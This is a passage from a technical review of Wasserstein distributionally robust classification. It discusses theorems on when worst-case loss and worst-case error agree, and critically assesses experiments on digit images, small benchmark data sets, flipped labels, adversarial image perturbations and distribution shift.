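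Their first theorem, in the October 2026 revision of the paper, says that only the zero-one loss qualifies, up to trivial changes. The worst-case loss and the worst-case error order all classifiers identically, for every training set and every radius, exactly when the loss has the form

b_y + a · (zero-one loss), with a > 0,

where the offset b_y depends only on the label. Since the adversary cannot change labels, the offsets add the same constant for every classifier. The loss must therefore be flat on correct predictions. The hinge loss and the logloss are not. If all labels are +1, the constant scores 0.5 and 2 are both always correct, yet the logloss is 0.47 for one and 0.13 for the other.

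The same form is necessary even if one allows disagreements that only break a tie. Le and colleagues prove this by requiring only that a strictly higher worst-case error always go with a strictly higher worst-case loss.

Their second theorem shows how large the disagreement can be for losses under which a barely correct prediction is no better than a barely wrong one, including the hinge loss, the logloss and its multi-class form, cross-entropy. For every positive radius, there are a training set and two classifiers such that the first has a worst-case error of 0 and the second has a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 1, but the second has the lower worst-case loss.

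In a small example with the hinge loss and ε = 0.1, all emails have label +1, with 99% of them at x = 0 and 1% at x = 30. Filter A gives every input the score 0.001, so it classifies every email correctly but has a hinge loss of 0.999 everywhere. Filter B gives the score −0.001 to inputs up to 10 and the score 1 beyond. The adversary can move half of the distant emails, a mass of 0.005, back to x = 10. Filter B then misclassifies 99.5% of the emails, yet its worst-case hinge loss is 0.995 × 1.001 ≈ 0.996, which is lower than filter A's.

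The theorems compare pairs of classifiers but do not describe what training returns. In this example, a constant score of 1 has a worst-case hinge loss and a worst-case error of 0. Training over all functions would return it, or one equally good, instead of A or B. The disagreement between the two criteria matters when the choice is between a few given classifiers, or when the class of rules is too small to contain one that minimizes both.

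The theorems also cover more than the linear classifiers considered here, because they allow all measurable scoring functions, and filter B is not linear. A property that fails when all measurable functions are allowed could in principle hold when only linear ones are. The extreme case of the second theorem cannot occur for linear rules. With unrestricted inputs and a positive radius, the adversary can always push a little mass across a flat boundary, so the worst-case error of a linear rule is never exactly 0.

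The 90/10 example shows that linear rules can nonetheless come close. At ε = 0.05, w = −0.1 has a lower worst-case hinge loss than any positive w, but its worst-case error is 0.905, compared with 0.6 for positive w. The difference in error grows if the inputs lie further out. Suppose 99% of the mass is at x = 10 with label +1 and 1% is at x = 10,000 with label −1. At the same radius, the worst-case error is 0.015 for positive w and 0.99 for negative w, but robust training with the hinge loss still returns a negative weight.

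## What experiments show about accuracy and robustness

With fixed labels and unrestricted inputs, the robust classifier is the same as a norm-penalised one, so no experiment can distinguish them. A fair test of what Wasserstein training adds has to compare a finite label-flip cost κ with κ = ∞, which fixes the labels, and tune the radius equally carefully for both. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 for accuracy on ordinary test data.

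### Handwritten digits

One experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, to test three pairs that are easy to confuse: 1 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9. Each of 100 trials trained a linear support vector machine with ∞-norm transport on 500 randomly drawn images and tested it on 12,000 others. The experiment covered a range of radii for each of five values of κ, from 0.1 to ∞.

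At every radius, average accuracy was highest at κ = 0.25 and fell markedly for smaller and larger values of κ. Peak accuracy with κ = 0.25 was only slightly higher than with κ = ∞, but accuracy stayed near its peak over a much wider range of radii, so choosing a slightly wrong radius reduces accuracy less.

Accuracy depends on κ even as the radius ε shrinks to zero, although κ drops out of the problem at ε = 0. With 784 pixel weights and 500 images, many weight vectors can minimise the training loss equally well. A tiny radius selects among them, and the selection depends on κ.

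A learner cannot use the 12,000 test images to find the best ε and κ, so in a second experiment the same group chose both by cross-validation on the 500 training images. They also replaced the linear rule with kernel classifiers, which require the Euclidean norm. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, first for the norm-penalised machine (κ = ∞) and then for the robust one.

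| Digits | Polynomial kernel | Laplacian kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 98.9 → 99.1 | 98.3 → 98.5 | 99.1 → 99.2 |
| 3 and 8 | 95.2 → 97.0 | 96.5 → 96.8 | 97.0 → 97.2 |
| 4 and 9 | 95.0 → 96.5 | 95.8 → 96.0 | 96.8 → 96.9 |

The standard deviation between trials was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. For distinguishing 3 from 8 with the polynomial kernel, the error falls by more than a third, from 4.8% to 3.0%, a gain several times larger than the standard deviation. With the Gaussian kernel, the gain is 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 0.3. That gain is probably real, because an average over 100 trials is about ten times more precise than a single trial. But in a single training run, random variation would hide a difference of two images in a thousand.

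The large gains also occur only where the penalised machine did badly. The penalised Gaussian machine already gets 97.0% on the digits 3 and 8, the same as the robust polynomial machine, and does better than it on 4 and 9. If the learner can also choose the kernel, a finite κ improves accuracy on these digits by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

### Ten small data sets

The third experiment used ten benchmark data sets from the public UCI repository, each with at most 1,000 examples. Most have far more examples of one class than of the other, which makes accuracy misleading, so the researchers measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC, given here in percent, is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The researchers trained linear classifiers on a random 75% of each data set, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over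 100 trials. They chose all the parameters by cross-validation. Each pair below gives the norm-penalised machine first and the robust one second.

| Data set | No penalty | ∞-norm transport | 2-norm transport | 1-norm transport | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 91.6 | 91.5 / 92.0 | 92.0 / 92.3 | 91.9 / 92.2 | 2.0–3.2 |
| Blood transfusion | 73.7 | 73.8 / 75.5 | 74.9 / 75.5 | 75.4 / 75.4 | 3.4–3.8 |
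| Climate model | 93.8 | 94.4 / 94.3 | 94.3 / 94.0 | 93.6 / 93.9 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Cylinder | 72.0 | 71.2 / 72.1 | 71.3 / 71.8 | 71.5 / 72.2 | 3.7–4.1 |
| Heart | 90.4 | 90.1 / 90.3 | 90.6 / 90.9 | 90.5 / 90.7 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Ionosphere | 85.0 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 90.4 / 89.9 | 86.0 / 87.2 | 3.7–4.9 |
| Liver disorders | 60.5 | 61.1 / 61.7 | 61.2 / 61.7 | 61.1 / 61.8 | 0.0–0.7 |
| QSAR | 90.5 | 90.5 / 91.0 | 90.5 / 91.2 | 90.6 / 91.1 | 1.5–1.6 |
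| Splice | 92.1 | 93.0 / 93.1 | 92.5 / 92.6 | 92.0 / 92.5 | 0.0–0.4 |
| Thoracic surgery | 61.7 | 61.5 / 64.6 | 64.4 / 64.3 | 64.0 / 64.6 | 6.3–7.1 |

In the table from Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, the robust machine does better in 24 of the 30 comparisons, ties in one and does worse in five, although they describe it as consistently better across all data sets. The average gain is about half a point. The largest gain, 3.1 points on thoracic surgery, mostly reflects a poor choice of norm, since the 2-norm penalty alone reaches 64.4 there. When each method uses its best norm on each data set, the average gain falls to 0.2 points.

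The spread across trials is usually several times larger than these gains. It is also hard to use in a significance test, because the trials reshuffle the same few hundred examples and are far from independent. On liver disorders and splice, the unpenalised support vector machine has a spread of 0.0. Since 100 random splits would hardly ever produce that, those two datasets probably used a fixed split. Overall, the results suggest a small advantage that appears more often than expected by chance. However, the benchmarks are small and researchers have reused them for years, and none of the competing methods is more modern than a support vector machine.

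A test on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, which are labelled for 20 kinds of object, gave a similar result. The researchers converted each image into 1,000 features with a pre-trained neural network and trained one linear classifier per object. Mean average precision, a score loosely similar to AUC, was 69.92 for the penalised machine and 70.69 for the robust one. Four of the 20 objects account for nearly all of the gain, and the penalised machine was slightly ahead on five.

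### Accuracy and confident mistakes in logistic regression

In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared plain, norm-penalised and robust logistic regression, using 1-norm transport with κ fixed at 1. They trained on 60% of each UCI data set, or on 1,000 MNIST images, and averaged the results over 100 trials. Besides accuracy, they measured the conditional value-at-risk of the logloss, the average loss on the worst-predicted test examples.

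| Data | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, penalised | Accuracy, robust | Tail loss, penalised | Tail loss, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 84.8 ± 4.3 | 86.1 ± 3.1 | 87.0 ± 2.6 | 4.2 ± 1.5 | 3.5 ± 2.0 |
| Thoracic surgery | 82.7 ± 2.0 | 83.1 ± 2.0 | 83.8 ± 2.0 | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.2 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.2 | 95.8 ± 1.2 | 1.3 ± 0.4 | 0.9 ± 0.2 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 97.8 ± 0.6 | 98.0 ± 0.3 | 98.6 ± 0.2 | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.38 ± 0.06 |
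| MNIST 4 and 9 | 93.7 ± 1.1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 1.45 ± 0.20 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |
| MNIST 5 and 6 | 94.9 ± 1.6 | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 96.7 ± 0.4 | 1.35 ± 0.20 | 0.84 ± 0.08 |

The accuracy gains over the penalty are between 0.3 and 1 percentage point. They are at least as large as the spread on the digits but smaller than the spread on the UCI data. Accuracy can mean little on unbalanced data such as the thoracic surgery set, where 400 of the 470 patients survived the first year. Always predicting survival would be right 85% of the time there, more often than any of the three classifiers.

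The drop in tail loss is more convincing. On the digits it is between 25% and 43%, well outside the spread. A finite κ should have this effect because it penalises large margins, and a large margin on the wrong side makes the logloss large. The gain matters to someone who uses the predicted probabilities, for instance to decide which emails a person should check, but much less to someone who only needs the label.

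In a simulation with ten features and 100 training examples, a larger radius lowered the loss on the worst-predicted examples but raised the average loss.

### Wrong labels

Ho-Nguyen and Wright tested classifiers on training data with deliberately wrong labels. They generated 10,000 examples with ten features, where the true label is the sign of the first feature. They then picked 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples at random, flipped the labels of the positive ones, and moved those points further from the true boundary so that they looked like clear cases. This made about 5%, 10% or 15% of all labels wrong.

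One experiment used training data with some labels flipped to compare the hinge loss with the ramp loss, whose minimization under the same penalty solves the robust problem for the zero-one loss. Test error, averaged over 20 repetitions and measured on 100,000 clean examples, rose steeply with the share of flipped labels for the hinge classifier and changed much less for the ramp classifier. The ramp loss is non-convex, but this seemed to do little harm, at least on clean data. With ten features and 1,600 examples, descent reached the same solution from all 20 random starting points in every data set tested.

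The experiment demonstrates well what capping the loss achieves, but it is weak evidence for label-flip protection. Both methods have κ = ∞, so neither adversary can change a label, and the errors are placed where they do the most damage under an uncapped loss.

Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, use a finite κ on mislabelled data. They study federated learning, in which several sites train a shared classifier without pooling their records, here with more than two classes. Each site has its own type-1 ball around its own data and adds random noise to what it sends to protect individual records. The tests use five small data sets split across four sites, with 10% of the training labels flipped and the test labels left clean. The score is Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every class equally,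 with 1 as the best possible value.

Among the three private methods, the robust one came first on Iris, Wine and Seeds, second on Penguins and last on Dermatology. It scored 0.564 on Iris against 0.559 for private stochastic gradient descent, and 0.733 against 0.690 on Seeds, with standard deviations of roughly 0.07 to 0.15. On Dermatology it scored 0.505 against 0.599 for stochastic gradient descent. Privacy noise dominates these results, and without it the federated robust model scores 0.981 on Seeds. Every noise-free model in the comparison is robust, so the experiment can't show how much the Wasserstein ball helped against the flipped labels.

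A direct test of whether a finite κ helps with wrong labels would flip a known share of labels and compare finite κ with κ = ∞, both tuned by cross-validation. None of these experiments does that. On MNIST, κ = 0.25 performed best even though almost all the labels are correct, which suggests that a finite κ helps for another reason. It seems to act as a second form of regularisation that discourages overconfidence.

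### Adversarial inputs

A type-∞ limit on the change to each input models deliberate tampering better than a type-1 limit on the average change. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. It replaces the logloss with the logloss after the worst permitted change to each input, which is still convex and Lipschitz, and then minimises the worst case of this new loss over a type-1 ball. The table gives the paper's test errors for distinguishing 1s from 7s after training on 1,000 MNIST images, averaged over 25 runs, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

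| Attack on each test image | Plain logistic regression | Trained against the attack | Trained against the attack, with a type-1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55% | 1.55% | 0.64% |
| 1-norm, size 68/255 | 2.17% | 1.84% | 0.66% |
| 2-norm, size 128/255 | 99.93% | 3.36% | 2.40% |
| ∞-norm, size 8/255 | 100.00% | 2.60% | 2.20% |

The 2-norm and ∞-norm attacks make plain logistic regression misclassify almost every image. Training against the attack prevents almost all of the added errors, and also using the type-1 Wasserstein ball lowers the error rate by up to one more percentage point. Without an attack, the ball more than halves the error rate. So the ball mainly corrects for having only 1,000 training images, while the per-image limit on perturbations protects against the attack.

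Plain logistic regression is a weak baseline for the Wasserstein ball, however, because it has no penalty. Selvi and colleagues left out κ = ∞, but their grid includes κ = 784, the number of pixels. No image has a 1-norm above 784, so without attacks that setting is exactly norm-penalised logistic regression. Some of the drop from 1.55% to 0.64% may therefore come from ordinary regularisation. In the 2015 experiment, which used the same digits, transport norm and number of training images, the penalty alone provided 0.2 of the 0.8 points gained over plain logistic regression.

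One experiment used ten UCI data sets, with only 15% of each for training and a small 2-norm attack of size 0.05. The average error was 23.2% for plain logistic regression, 21.7% after training against the attack, and 17.8% when the Wasserstein ball was added to that training. Adding the ball lowered the error on all ten data sets. Here too, the comparison doesn't include a model with a tuned norm penalty. The experiments also assume that the learner knows the strength and type of the attack in advance.

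Le and colleagues measured how much a Wasserstein adversary can lower the accuracy of neural networks that others had already trained. They searched for the most harmful distribution within a given radius of photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using the ∞-norm. The radius was 8/255 for the CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet, where 1/255 is one step of pixel brightness. The table shows the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached on one network per data set, all of the same design.

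| Data | No attack | Type-∞ | Type-2 | Type-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

All three networks keep much of their accuracy when each image may change by up to the same small amount. They lose nearly all of it under a type-1 budget of the same size, which limits only the average change. The type-1 adversary leaves images that the network already misclassifies unchanged and alters the others more. On ImageNet, the network misclassifies 47% of images, so the others can change by about 7.6/255 on average. Across all 18 networks tested, the strongest attack under the type-1 budget reduced average accuracy to 18.0% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on CIFAR-100 and 8.8% on ImageNet. The true worst case may be lower still, since an attack can miss the most harmful distribution.

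These attacks were run on neural networks that had already been trained. They show that resistance to changes limited per image does not carry over to changes limited only on average across images, so the first is an unreliable proxy for the second. They provide no evidence about linear classifiers trained with a type-1 Wasserstein ball.

### Shifts between training and deployment

Tests of whether a classifier stays accurate when the data change mostly use tables of records, such as census or hospital data, collected in different places or years. In *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled natural shifts across five such data sets and ran 60,000 configurations of methods, including distributionally robust ones. They found that the most common shifts change the relation between inputs and labels, so the same input has a different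 probability of a positive label in the new population.

A Wasserstein ball with fixed labels is poorly suited to label shifts, because it can only imitate them by moving inputs. If the distance κ assigned to a label change is finite, the ball includes these shifts directly, but only for a share of the labels up to ε/κ, where ε is the ball's radius.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 binary classification tasks, each with a built-in shift, in areas such as finance, education and health. In its experiments, a model's accuracy on the shifted population tends to rise roughly linearly with its accuracy on the original one. Methods designed for robustness across populations can narrow the gap between the two accuracies, but they lose accuracy on the original population. The size of the gap is strongly related to how much the mix of labels changes.

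*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares robust training with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, using scores averaged over five data sets. XGBoost has a mean score of 72.9 and a worst-group score of 46.0. Robust training with a χ² ball scores 70.0 and 47.8, so it gains 1.8 points for the worst group but loses 2.9 on average. With a Kullback–Leibler ball, it scores 69.0 and 43.2, which is worse than XGBoost on both measures.

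Unlike Wasserstein balls, these balls only reweight the training examples, so under the zero-one loss, minimising the worst-case loss over them gives the same classifiers as minimising the training error. According to Le and colleagues, Hu and colleagues showed in 2018 that surrogate losses can have the same weakness. Under suitable assumptions, when the learner may use any scoring function, some minimiser of the worst-case loss over a divergence ball also minimises the ordinary classification error on the training data. The proof does not apply to Wasserstein balls, so the disappointing results for reweighting methods do not settle how well Wasserstein methods perform.

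Few experiments directly test Wasserstein training under distribution shift, and in those the researchers built the shifts themselves. Hernandez and colleagues altered five features in the test data of a simulated pump-fault problem. Their robust method was the best of the private methods at every privacy level where any of those methods was informative, and its lead was clearest at moderate levels. They note that a Wasserstein ball is meant for this type of shift, which also makes the test favourable to their method.

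*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* compares Wasserstein training with ordinary training on a regression problem as the probability of a shift rises from 0 to 0.25. The robust method's error is 9.7% lower with no shift and 4.8% lower at a probability of 0.25. If the method protected specifically against shift, its advantage should grow as a shift becomes more likely. The pattern looks more like the general benefit of regularisation, although the models are non-linear and the task is not classification.

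### Is the method too pessimistic?

Critics say that guarding against the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball makes classifiers too conservative. The clearest support comes from 2015 simulations by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues. With ten features of standard deviation 1, 100 training examples and κ = 1, the weights were close to zero for every radius of 0.1 or more, which makes the logloss about 0.69 on every example.

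This limits the shifts the ball can cover. Two distributions whose means differ by δ are at least δ apart in Wasserstein distance. In that simulation, any ball small enough to leave a useful classifier therefore excludes every population whose average input has moved by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Real populations can easily shift further. The classifier may still perform well after such a shift, but the worst-case loss no longer bounds its loss there.

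The same paper reports better results for the narrower purpose of correcting for a small sample. In another simulation with ten features, the researchers recorded how often the worst-case loss was at least as high as the loss on 10,000 test examples. This bound held in 95% of runs at a radius of about 0.2 for 10 training examples, 0.02 for 100 and 0.003 for 1,000. Accuracy rose with the radius while the bound still failed in some runs, and fell once the bound almost always held. The radius that made the bound reliable was therefore close to the radius that made the classifier most accurate.

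The researchers interpret the 95% as the probability that the ball contains the true distribution, which cannot be right. For any 1,000 training inputs, at least 90% of the probability of a ten-dimensional standard normal lies more than 0.5 from every input in the ∞-norm. A ball containing this distribution therefore needs a radius of at least 0.45, 150 times the radius of 0.003 at which the bound held. So the pessimism comes largely from choosing radii to cover the true distribution, which the bound does not require.

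In the 2019 experiments, which used simulated data with 20 features, three radii shrank roughly like 1/√N as the number of training examples N grew from 10 to 1,000. These were the radius chosen by cross-validation, the radius with the lowest test error, and the smallest radius at which the bound held in 95% of trials. This rate appeared without limits on the weights, although the theorem that gives it assumes them. In the 2015 experiments, the radii shrank faster, roughly like 1/N, so the rate evidently depends on the problem.

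Bounds on the error rate are less useful because they are wide. For a classifier trained on 100 examples in the 2019 simulation, the interval between the best-case and worst-case error covered the true error 95% of the time at a radius of about 0.009, but it ran from 0.8% to 16.2%. On the Ionosphere data in 2015, the corresponding interval ran from 0% to 19%.

Selvi and colleagues respond to this criticism by giving the adversary a smaller set of distributions to choose from. Their method uses auxiliary data from a related source, such as synthetic records or digits written by other people. The true distribution should lie within some distance of the training data and some distance of the auxiliary data, so the adversary may only use distributions within both distances. The exact problem is NP-hard for the logloss, so they solve a convex approximation. With 1,000 auxiliary digits written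 by high-school students, the error without attacks fell from 0.64% to 0.53%. On the ten UCI data sets, synthetic auxiliary data lowered the average error from 17.8% to 16.3%.

The guarantee for the smaller set requires the distance between the true and auxiliary distributions, which a learner seldom knows. Selvi and colleagues suggest choosing this distance by cross-validation, which makes the classifier less pessimistic but gives up the formal guarantee. They also note that the auxiliary ball stops helping once training data are plentiful, because its radius cannot shrink below the distance between the two distributions.
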